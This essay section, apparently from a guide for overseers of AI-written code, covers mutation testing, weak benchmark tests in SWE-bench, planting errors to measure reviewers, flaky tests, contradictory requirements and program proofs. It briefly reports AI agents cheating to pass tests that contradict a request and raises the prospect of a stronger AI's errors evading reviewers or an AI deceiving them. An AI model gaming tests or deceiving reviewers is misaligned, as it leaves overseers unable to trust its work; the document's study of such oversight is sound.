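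Suppose a website admits anyone for whom `age >= 18` is true, where age is always a whole number. The programmer has written tests for ages 10 and 30. The table shows whether these tests catch each of four mutants.

| Mutant | Tests at 10 and 30 | Tests at 10, 18 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` | Missed | Caught |
| `age < 18` | Caught | Caught |
| `age == 18` | Caught | Caught |
| `age > 17` | Equivalent | Equivalent |

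The mutant `age > 18` wrongly rejects people who are exactly 18, but it gives the right answer for 10 and 30. The two original tests therefore detect two of the three non-equivalent mutants, a score of 67%. Adding a test at 18 raises the score to 100%. Code coverage, a simpler measure, is the share of the code that the tests run. It would not have revealed the gap, because the rule is a single line that the first two tests already run.

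`age > 17` is clearly equivalent, but other cases take more thought. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching notes on mutation testing, uses a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning `a` if `a < b` and `b` otherwise. Changing `<` to `<=` affects which one it returns only when the two are equal, so the result is always the same. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people have to identify some by hand. Any they overlook make the score too low.

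Real bugs are often much bigger than one changed symbol. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) justifies using small changes anyway by the "coupling effect", the assumption that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward) also assumes that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is either right or "close" to right. If both assumptions hold, tests that catch every small change should catch most real bugs.

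Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. The second explicitly excludes programmers who misunderstand the task, and an AI model that misreads a request can write a polished program that does something else entirely. The same assumptions matter when people test a formal specification by checking whether it rules out mutants.

### Whether mutants resemble real bugs

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested the coupling effect on 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five large Java programs. Each bug came with a weaker set of tests that had missed it and a stronger set that caught it, since developers often add or strengthen a test when they fix a bug. If mutants resemble real bugs, the stronger set should also detect more mutants, and it did for 73% of the bugs.

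The connection was often weak. When the new test didn't run any additional code, it detected only two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests detected none.

For the other 95 bugs, the stronger tests detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues thought that better or new kinds of mutant could represent 32 of these bugs. In one, the code called a function that finds the first dot in a name when the programmer needed the last one. They saw no obvious way to represent the remaining 63, most of which were faulty algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite.

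One bug in a mathematics library shows how subtle bugs can be. The program checked whether u or v was zero by testing whether u × v was zero. That is correct on paper, but u and v were whole numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. If a product is too big to fit, the computer drops the leading bits, and the remaining bits can all be zero. With 32-bit numbers, 65,536 × 65,536 comes out as 0. A tool that makes small random changes to the correct code is unlikely to produce this bug.

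Just and colleagues also found that sets of tests with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real bugs. But a larger set will usually catch more mutants and more bugs because it contains more tests. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) compared sets of the same size, using 299 bugs in Java and C programs. With size held constant, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection fell from about 0.35–0.75 to about 0.05–0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

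A high score still helped find many of the bugs. Among test sets of each size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% with randomly chosen ones. The top sets were better at finding 138 of the 231 Java bugs, by an average of 11%, and 59 of the 68 C bugs, by an average of 46%. For the other bugs, the difference was not statistically significant. Most real bugs had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but fewer than 1% of all mutants behaved like a real bug, so the rest mostly added noise to the score.

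An undetected mutant is therefore a useful hint about which test to write next, but a mutation score of 90% doesn't mean the tests catch 90% of real bugs. An overseer shouldn't treat the remaining 10% as the false acceptance rate.

Companies mostly need mutation testing for its hints about how to improve their tests. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which it led to better tests for a safety-critical industrial system of about 60,000 lines of code. However, the study had only two real bugs to check this against. More recently, Meta has built ACH, a tool that combines mutants with AI-written tests. Engineers specify which kinds of fault it should guard against (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe to Generate*).

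### Weak tests in AI coding benchmarks

Researchers have used mutants to examine SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes the project's tests. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix someone else might write.

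Li and colleagues' system, PROBE, starts from the developers' fix for each problem and makes wrong versions of it. Versions made with simple mechanical changes, like those in the age example, passed the tests for 50 of the 500 problems. Versions written by the AI model GPT-5-mini, which could read the tests, passed for 380. Together, the two methods found a gap in the tests for 77% of the problems. A few of the versions that passed may be harmless, because PROBE's filters for equivalent mutants are imperfect.

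In one problem, the developers had changed how a function in the web framework Django rewrites special characters. A second function reads that output to build web links, so they had to update it too. An agent called Trae changed only the first function. Its patch passed the tests because they never checked the links.

PROBE then uses GPT-5-mini to write tests meant to reject the surviving wrong versions. It keeps a test only if the developers' fix passes and at least one wrong version fails. Harmless rewrites of the developers' fix, such as one with renamed variables, must also pass. This produced 1,014 new tests for 211 problems.

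Li and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from ten leading agents. The tests rejected 329 patches that the benchmark had accepted, about 8.5% of the total, and the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Two of the researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches and concluded that all were wrong, although elsewhere they describe one rejection as ambiguous.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on the same benchmark. Its system first has GPT-5 write new tests based on the developers' fix, including tests for related code that the original tests didn't run. GPT-5 then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three AI models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the problem and whether it is in fact equivalent to the correct fix. The system adds a test to reject any wrong patch that still passes, and loosens any test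 that an equivalent patch fails.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. The mutants helped a good deal in catching wrong patches. GPT-5's first tests exposed wrong patches on 190 problems, and extra tests for code that hadn't run raised the number only to 198. Adding tests based on the mutants raised it to 251.

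Both 8.5% and 19.8% are imperfect estimates of the share of wrong patches. New tests can miss errors, which makes the estimate too low, or check for something the task didn't require, which makes it too high. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand, found that those for 53 of the 500 problems were too strict, and corrected them. Excluding those problems entirely lowers the 19.8% to 15.2%.

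It isn't always clear what a task requires, either. One problem involved passing a database password to a program that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but the only password in the original test was the word "secret", so 25 patches passed without converting anything. They would fail if the password were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong, which is reasonable if the developers' fix defines the task, but their summary of the request doesn't mention numbers.

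These percentages are the share of accepted patches that were wrong, which also makes the original tests look better than they were. The share of wrong patches that the tests accepted is a better measure of how well they catch errors. The original tests rejected 21.2% of the leading agent's patches, and Yu and colleagues' tests rejected another 16.6%. If all those rejections were correct, 37.8% of the patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted about 44% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for PROBE's ten agents gives an average of about 22%. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may write fewer wrong patches, but that wouldn't make the tests better at catching them.

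Harder problems do not necessarily come with better tests either. Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had scored only 45.9%. Scores there fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

A set of tests can have a high mutation score and still be unreliable. If it passed only the developers' exact fix, it would detect every mutant but also reject every other correct solution. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often tests accept incorrect patches and how often they reject correct ones. They asked AI agents to write tests for 619 problems, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches that official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect.

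| Agent that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Problems with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. They still judged every patch correctly on more problems than any other agent's tests did, though their lead over the next best could be due to chance. An overseer with plenty of submissions to choose from might accept losing correct patches in order to catch more wrong ones. Some of the apparent errors could be errors in the official tests, although Lu and colleagues had tried to remove problems whose tests were weak or too closely tied to one solution.

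### Planting errors for reviewers

An overseer can test a reviewer in the same way, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI model and whether the work is a program or a proof written in prose. The overseer plants some errors in the work, keeps a list of them, and asks the reviewer to find every error.

Suppose the overseer plants 20 errors. The reviewer finds 15 of them, along with 9 natural errors that were there already. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found 75% of those too. The total is then:

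natural errors ≈ natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found) = 9 × 20/15 = 12

About three natural errors remain. Someone has to confirm that the nine are real errors, because false alarms would inflate the estimate.

With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. A reviewer with a true detection rate anywhere from about 51% to 91% could find 15 of them by chance. About nine natural errors would remain if the rate were 51%, and about one if it were 91%.

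A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) concluded that hand-planted bugs seemed harder for tests to detect than real bugs, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real bugs. If planted errors were also harder for a reviewer to find, fewer than three errors would remain. But only one program in the study had real bugs, 38 in all, and people had written it.

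When the producer is a stronger AI system, the mismatch will probably go the other way. A strong system can find and fix its own obvious mistakes before it submits anything, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be hard to spot. The overseer can plant only errors they can think of. Suppose the reviewer catches 75% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones. If the reviewer found nine natural errors, there were about 30 to begin with, and about 21 remain instead of three. In both cases, the overseer would see the same results, 15 planted errors and nine natural ones.

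PROBE shows that how weak tests look can depend heavily on who plants the errors. The tests looked weak on 10% of the problems when the errors were mechanical changes, but on 76% when an AI model that could read the tests wrote the wrong versions.

Using one check to grade another avoids the need to plant errors, but it can fail too. UTBoost, an earlier test-strengthening method, rejected 129 of the accepted patches in Li and colleagues' experiment, and PROBE rejected only 14 of those 129, or 11%. If PROBE caught 11% of all wrong patches, its 329 rejections would imply that about 3,000 of the roughly 3,850 accepted patches were wrong, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two methods detect different kinds of mistake, so PROBE's catch rate on the patches UTBoost rejected is a poor guide to its catch rate on the other wrong patches.

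### How well reviewers find known errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of correct and flawed work for testing reviewers, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialist subjects, including the constructed language Lojban. Some of the errors were planted and others occurred naturally. Experts have recorded what is wrong for most of them.

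The programming collection has 648 solutions to competition problems, and GPT-4 had planted a subtle bug in about half of them. Programmers reviewing these solutions passed about 2% of the faulty ones. In the medical collection, doctors reviewed answers that GPT-4 had written, and the errors were ones it made naturally. The doctors could look things up and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but individual doctors still passed about 56% of the wrong answers.

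The subjects are too different for this to prove that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. The programmers could confirm a suspicion because they had to supply an input on which the faulty program failed, and the doctors had no similar check. Recchia and colleagues also deliberately chose medical questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. But an overseer who had measured reviewers only on planted bugs in short programs would have badly misjudged how they would do on medical answers.

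Recchia and colleagues also distinguished between noticing that something is wrong and identifying the error. In one task, programmers judged explanations of why a program was right or wrong. Their judgments were correct 92% of the time, but when an explanation was bad, their account of the problem matched the experts' only 60% of the time. This fell to 26% when the explanation reached the right verdict about the program for the wrong reasons. Some of the mismatches may arise because two experts can describe the same flaw differently. AI models showed a similar gap. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at telling whether a solution was flawed, but much worse at finding the error.

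An overseer should credit a reviewer with catching an error planted in a solution only when the reviewer identifies that error. A reviewer who calls the solution wrong because of an imaginary problem has missed the planted error, and counting it as found would overstate how many errors the reviewer catches. The overseer should also include some correct work to measure false alarms.

Planted errors have also served as training material. In 2024, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into AI-written code, then used that code to train AI critics to find errors. Recchia and colleagues adapted the idea for 191 science questions. GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions. Experts, most of them with PhDs, then revised many of the drafts so the errors would fool non-experts who had time to search the internet. Recchia and colleagues caution that even these errors may differ from those of an AI system trying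 to deceive its reviewers.

By 2026, AI models were planting the errors, as in PROBE and SWE-ABS. Lu and colleagues instead used mistakes that agents had made while trying to solve real problems. They trained a small open-weight model to write tests, using examples chosen for how well their tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of problems on which the model's tests judged every patch correctly rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. It rose only to 2.3% when they chose the same amount of training data by a simpler standard, which was whether the tests failed on the original bug and passed on the official fix.

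Natural mistakes like these are more realistic than planted ones, but an overseer can collect only those that a person or test has already caught. The collection leaves out a stronger system's errors that get past every available check, so a reviewer's score on it can still overstate how many of that system's errors the reviewer would catch.

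## Dealing with flaky tests and unclear requirements

Counting the errors a check catches makes sense only if the check gives the same result every time and people agree on what counts as an error. In software, often neither condition holds. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. Other tests give consistent results but enforce a requirement that nobody stated or that contradicts the request.

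### Why tests are flaky

In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 open-source projects 400 times each, half the time in a fixed order and half in random order. They found 7,571 flaky tests, or 0.86%.

Test order caused 59% of the flakiness. Most of the affected tests failed because an earlier test had left something behind, such as a changed setting. Others relied on an earlier test to set something up, such as a database connection. Another 28% of the flakiness came from the machines running the tests, for example when a disk was full or a software package failed to install. Gruber and colleagues examined 100 of the remaining tests by hand and attributed 42 to the network and 37 to randomness.

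One of those tests shuffled a deck of cards and checked that the top card had changed. A thorough shuffle of a full deck leaves the same card on top about one time in 52, so a correct program will sometimes fail the test. Another test looked up an address online and failed if the reply took more than ten seconds.

Timing was a minor cause in that sample but a major one elsewhere. *Empirical Analysis of Factors and their Effect on Test Flakiness* (2019) cites an early study of 201 fixes, in which 45% of the problems came from tests that didn't wait properly for an operation to finish. Concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, caused another 20%, and test order caused 12%. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), which covers 53 tests, waiting (34%) and concurrency (25%) were again the most common causes.

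The studies differ partly because the researchers found the tests in different ways. Gruber and colleagues shuffled the order of the tests, which exposes problems that a fixed order would hide. The other researchers looked at problems that developers had noticed and fixed.

Sometimes a test is flaky because the program itself has a defect. Suppose two customers try to book the last seat on a flight at the same moment, and the program occasionally sells it to both. A test for this will fail only when the timing is unlucky, so it looks like any other flaky test. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) used AI models to sort 559 reports of flaky tests at the software company SAP. They traced 6% to defects in the database being tested. The true share may be higher, since some of the 23% they attributed to concurrency could also have been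 database defects.

Large companies have a lot of flaky tests. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. Engineers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that it was real. Google has also found that larger tests are flaky more often, and that a test's size predicts flakiness better than the tool the test uses. This is awkward for an overseer, because larger tests are usually closer to how people will use the program.

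Flaky tests remain a problem. Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* attributes about 15% of failures in one of the company's main code repositories to them, and estimates that they take up more than 150,000 hours of developers' time a year.

### What retrying does

Small rates of flakiness add up quickly. If each of 100 tests independently fails by chance 2% of the time, a correct program passes them all with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%.

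The usual remedy is to rerun the failed test. Google lets engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it counts as failed only after three failures in a row. If each run has a 2% chance of failing by accident, the correct program fails a given test only eight times in a million (0.02³) and passes all 100 tests 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the program has a real fault that makes one of the tests fail in 20% of runs. Three failures in a row happen only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so the faulty program passes that test more than 99% of the time. A single run would catch the fault 20% of the time.

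An overseer who can run a test many times can do much better by counting the failures. The table compares four rules, assuming that the runs are independent.

| Rule for each test | Correct program passes all 100 tests | Fault caught |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 13% | 20% |
| Accept if any of three runs passes | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Accept only if all three runs pass | 0.2% | 49% |
| Run 50 times and reject at six or more failures | 95% | 95% |

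The last rule works because a test that fails 2% of the time should fail about once in 50 runs, and one that fails 20% of the time should fail about ten times. But the rule takes 5,000 runs in total, and 50 runs of a 15-minute test would take 12.5 hours on one machine. Rerunning only the tests that fail the first time takes much less time, but it misses the fault whenever its test passes on that first run, which is 80% of the time.

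Rarer failures take more runs to detect. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% sure that a passing test isn't flaky, even without counting flakiness caused by test order. That many runs gives about a 95% chance of catching a test that fails once in 57 runs.

Repeated runs of a test aren't always independent, either. The failures that Gruber and colleagues attributed to the machines were clustered, and a test could fail in all 20 runs of one batch and pass in all 20 of the next. Fifty quick reruns on a machine with a full disk reveal little about the program, so an overseer should spread reruns across different machines and times, and change the order of the tests.

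Ignoring tests with a history of flakiness risks missing real faults. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) studied 10,000 rounds of testing on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Tests that had been flaky at some point revealed more than a third of the faults. They also tried software that predicts which tests are flaky. It was right 99.2% of the time when it labelled a test flaky, yet developers who followed it would have missed about 76% of the faults. Both figures are possible because chance failures far outnumbered those caused by faults.

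The 76% figure leaves out some intermittent faults. Chromium reruns a failing test up to five times, and Haben and colleagues counted a fault only if every rerun failed. They would nearly always have recorded a fault that appears in 20% of runs as a flaky test.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Rerunning a test doesn't help if it checks for the wrong thing. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose tests accepted many wrong patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes tests that reject correct patches.

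OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that didn't matter. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description hadn't mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

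One problem was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in a program. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another problem, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and their tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and bad tests are a common reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems it found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Three experts had already reviewed each of the 500 to remove problems like these when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024.

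OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on some of the answers. This makes tests for unstated requirements even more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` option that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. A better programmer who hadn't seen those notes could easily have failed.

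OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks (34% of the benchmark) to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27% broken. Some task descriptions pointed towards behaviour that the tests would reject.

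The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these broken tasks have tests that are too weak. In others, the model may have guessed or memorized what the tests required.

Repairing such a benchmark takes a lot of expert time. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on problems that AI agents had flagged. The team repaired or removed 480 tasks, 66% of the total. That share is about twice OpenAI's estimate, probably because it includes tasks with defects that OpenAI would not have counted as breaking them.

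### Whether maintainers would accept the work

Developers also judge code by standards that no test covers, such as whether it is easy to read and follows the project's conventions. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much these standards matter. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, took part from three of the projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

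The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. Maintainers may differ in taste, or the projects' standards may have changed. The maintainers were also working without the automated checks they normally use.

METR allowed for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests.

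The adjustment is rough, because 47 patches are too few to estimate the 68% precisely. The true rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, which would adjust the raw 34% to somewhere between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests were too weak. Others worked but were badly written by the project's standards. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would usually get comments and revise, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of meeting those standards. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

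The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, because if tests often reject correct work, the maintainers should have found more valid patches. But 27 problems is a small sample, and even a badly designed test will reject many patches that are wrong. The maintainers were also strict, so they may have rejected some patches that OpenAI's engineers would have called correct.

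### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Some tasks are impossible because no program can satisfy both the request and the tests. It helps to find this out before giving the task to an AI agent, since agents often cheat to pass tests that contradict the request. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a system that looks for such contradictions and tries to prove them in Lean.

One task is to make the web framework Django print years with four digits, so that year 1 comes out as 0001. Biyani and Dvijotham altered a test so that it expected 001. SpecGuard handles this in three steps:

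1. An AI model reads the request and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended rule in Lean. Here the rule is to add zeros on the left until there are four digits.
2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean, without correcting them. The altered test becomes the demand that year 1 give "001".
3. The model writes a connector, which feeds the test's input to the rule and compares the results. The rule gives "0001", and Lean's kernel confirms that the two differ.

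Any program that follows the rule must therefore fail the test. The proof doesn't show whether the rule or the test is wrong. SpecGuard assumes that the request is right, so an overseer who suspects the request still has to ask whoever made it.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests in this way for 349 SWE-bench tasks and ran SpecGuard on them six times, using four AI models. It detected the contradiction in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts (62%). The detection rate depended heavily on what the Lean version had to represent, as these results for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

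| What the Lean rule has to represent | Detected | Undecided | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changes to stored information | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Only the inputs in the test | 72% | 28% | 1% |
| The behaviour of a surrounding framework | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Data prepared specially for the test | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| A demanding algorithm | 29% | 69% | 2% |

Tasks with specially prepared data were the most dangerous, because SpecGuard often wrongly cleared them. On tasks with demanding algorithms, it usually gave no verdict, which is safer. The first type had only 28 tasks and the second only 15, so the percentages are rough.

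SpecGuard also performed poorly when the altered test was unrelated to the request. For example, one request concerned stacking matrices, but the altered test checked a matrix multiplication. The request doesn't specify the result of the multiplication, so the right answer is "undecided". Sol gave no verdict on 57% of tasks with these unrelated tests but reported a contradiction in 40%, perhaps because it relied on the existing code or on general knowledge.

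Asking an AI model directly gave less cautious answers than using SpecGuard. Biyani and Dvijotham had Sol judge each task five times and took the majority verdict. This method detected 60% of the contradictions and wrongly cleared the other 40%. Sol was allowed to answer that it couldn't tell, but that was never the majority verdict. SpecGuard with Sol detected slightly fewer, 57%, but wrongly cleared only 8%.

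SpecGuard also reported contradictions in 6% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2% for the judge. If 100 of 1,000 tasks were contradictory, SpecGuard would flag about 57 of them, along with 54 sound ones. An overseer who also held back every undecided task would stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks but delay about 24% of the sound ones.

Altered tests may be easier to catch than natural mistakes. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 real contradictions from GitHub. SpecGuard detected nine of them, eight with Lean proofs.

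The proofs are useful only if the translations are accurate. An expert examined 60 translations and found that 52 represented the task faithfully. In one bad example, the connector reported a failed test regardless of what the test required. The verdict happened to be right, but the proof had no bearing on the test. Of the 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% came from the connector, most of the rest came from the translations, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

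### Whether to rerun the test or ask an expert

An overseer who doubts a test failure can start by rerunning the test on the same code. If the result changes, either the test is flaky or the program behaves inconsistently, and more runs will show how often. More runs don't help if the result stays the same, as when a test requires a function called `get_annotation` and fails every correct solution that lacks one.

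The overseer should then ask several experts what a correct program would do. The experts should read only the request and write down their answers before seeing the tests or each other's answers. If their answers differ, the request is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the test, the test is probably wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used a similar method, called blind re-implementation, to confirm its repairs.

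A majority vote among the experts can hide an ambiguous requirement. If three engineers think a discount applies to an order of exactly $100 and two think it doesn't, the request is ambiguous, and the overseer should ask the shop what it meant. Five answers from one AI model are a poor substitute for five experts, because they may all share the same misreading.

*REAP* (2026) describes a system that builds coding benchmarks and handles the two problems separately. The system first removes tasks with unclear requests and tests that have no connection to the change. It then runs the remaining tests several times to find and remove flaky ones.

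Some tests have both problems. About 10% of the SAP reports concerned tests that were too strict about the output. One such test required the database to return results in a particular order, but the order varied from run to run. Rerunning the test showed that it was flaky, but the developers still had to decide whether the order mattered. They decided that it didn't and changed the test.

Requirements can also change after everyone has agreed on them. *TestJack* (2026) notes that maintainers keep fixing benchmarks after release, so the number of solutions that pass depends on the version. Its audit therefore records which version of each benchmark it used. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift too, as AI agents write and review more of the code.

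Flaky tests and unclear requirements have much less troublesome counterparts in mathematics. A kernel that checks the same exported proof twice carries out the same steps and reaches the same result. If it runs out of memory or time, it gives no result, and the overseer can try again with a higher limit. Mathematical questions can be ambiguous, as several of Erdős's were, but people can settle the wording before anyone starts on a proof, and it doesn't change afterward. Software requirements can change after the code is written. If a shop raises the threshold for its discount from $100 to $150, a program that was correct becomes wrong even though its code is the same.

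## Proving a program correct, and what the proof leaves out

A test covers one input at a time, but a proof can cover every input a program may receive. That matters most for large systems. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, points out that if each of 1,000 modules independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only 37%.

A proof assistant that can check 17 million lines about the zeta function can also check that a program meets its specification, and AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. But a program proof depends on a specification and on assumptions about everything the program interacts with, and the proof can pass the check even if either is wrong.

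### How a program proof works

A precondition is what must be true when a program starts, and a postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. Proving a program correct means showing that whenever the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition will hold at the end.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Matplotlib sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the chart's limits from a simplified set of points. The corrected code has to return the smallest upright rectangle that contains every point.

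The postcondition, written in Lean, requires every point to lie inside the rectangle and each of the four sides to touch at least one point. Without the requirement about the sides, a rectangle a million units wide would also qualify, and the histogram would look tiny.

The top side alone is enough to show how the proof works. This code finds it:

```
top := height of the first point
for each remaining point p:
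    if height of p > top then
        top := height of p
```

The precondition is that there is at least one point. The postcondition is that no point is higher than `top` and at least one point has that height. The loop may run ten times or ten million times, so the proof can't cover each pass separately. Instead it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that the postcondition holds for the points visited so far.

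Before the loop starts, the program has visited only the first point, and `top` is that point's height, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before some pass. If the next point is higher than `top`, every earlier point is lower than the new one, and the program raises `top` to match it. If the next point isn't higher, `top` stays the same. The invariant still holds in both cases. When the loop ends, the program has visited every point, so the invariant is now the postcondition.

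A computer can check each of these steps. In Lean, someone writes the proof and the kernel checks it. Other tools, such as the Dafny programming language, turn the steps into logical formulas and give them to a solver, which looks for a proof automatically. Solvers save a lot of work, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that users often still have to supply loop invariants and other hints, which requires knowledge of logic that most developers don't have.

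The Matplotlib proof also relies on an assumption. The corrected code gets its points from an existing function, which Ma and colleagues did not verify. They assumed as an axiom that the function returns every point, in order, when instructed to keep them all. They tested this axiom on many inputs but did not prove it. If the function sometimes dropped a point, the chart could still be cut off and the proof would still be valid.

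### The 1979 argument

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who had helped introduce the coupling effect in mutation testing, were also prominent critics of program proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they and Perlis argued that program verification was "bound to fail".

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that people come to believe theorems through a social process, in which mathematicians restate a proof in their own terms, generalise it and use it. It claimed that program proofs could never go through this process because they are long, tedious and shallow, so nobody would want to read them or borrow their ideas. It concluded that people could only believe a program proof blindly or not at all.

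De Millo and colleagues also thought that a theorem can be much simpler to state than a program's specification. A child can understand the statement of the four-colour theorem, but the payroll program of the French national railway had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates. The specification of a real system can be about as long as the system itself, and it may change every day. They saw no reason to think that a proof would still apply to a new version of the program, even if only one line had changed.

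They also had two logical objections. First, what a user wants is informal and a program is formal, so someone has to make an informal step from one to the other. Second, a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently, but in practice programmers who run into trouble adjust each to fit the other.

Finally, they considered fully automatic verification out of the question. They wrote that even if a machine did print "VERIFIED", the programmer wouldn't know the limits within which the program worked or what would happen beyond them.

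Many of the readers whose letters appear in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* agreed, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport did not. He compared testing a program to geometry before Euclid, when people could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams. He argued that a program without a demonstration of why it is correct is like a conjecture, and that a general election can't decide whether a theorem is correct. He wanted people who published programs to justify them by the ordinary human standards of mathematicians, but he did not demand machine-checked proofs.

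W. D. Maurer accepted that there was an informal step. He distinguished program correctness, which is whether the program meets its specification, from specification correctness, which is whether the specification is what the users wanted. People can prove only program correctness, and Maurer thought specification errors were usually more common. He expected verified programs to fail the way workers cause trouble when they follow every rule to the letter. For example, a payment program might send a check for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

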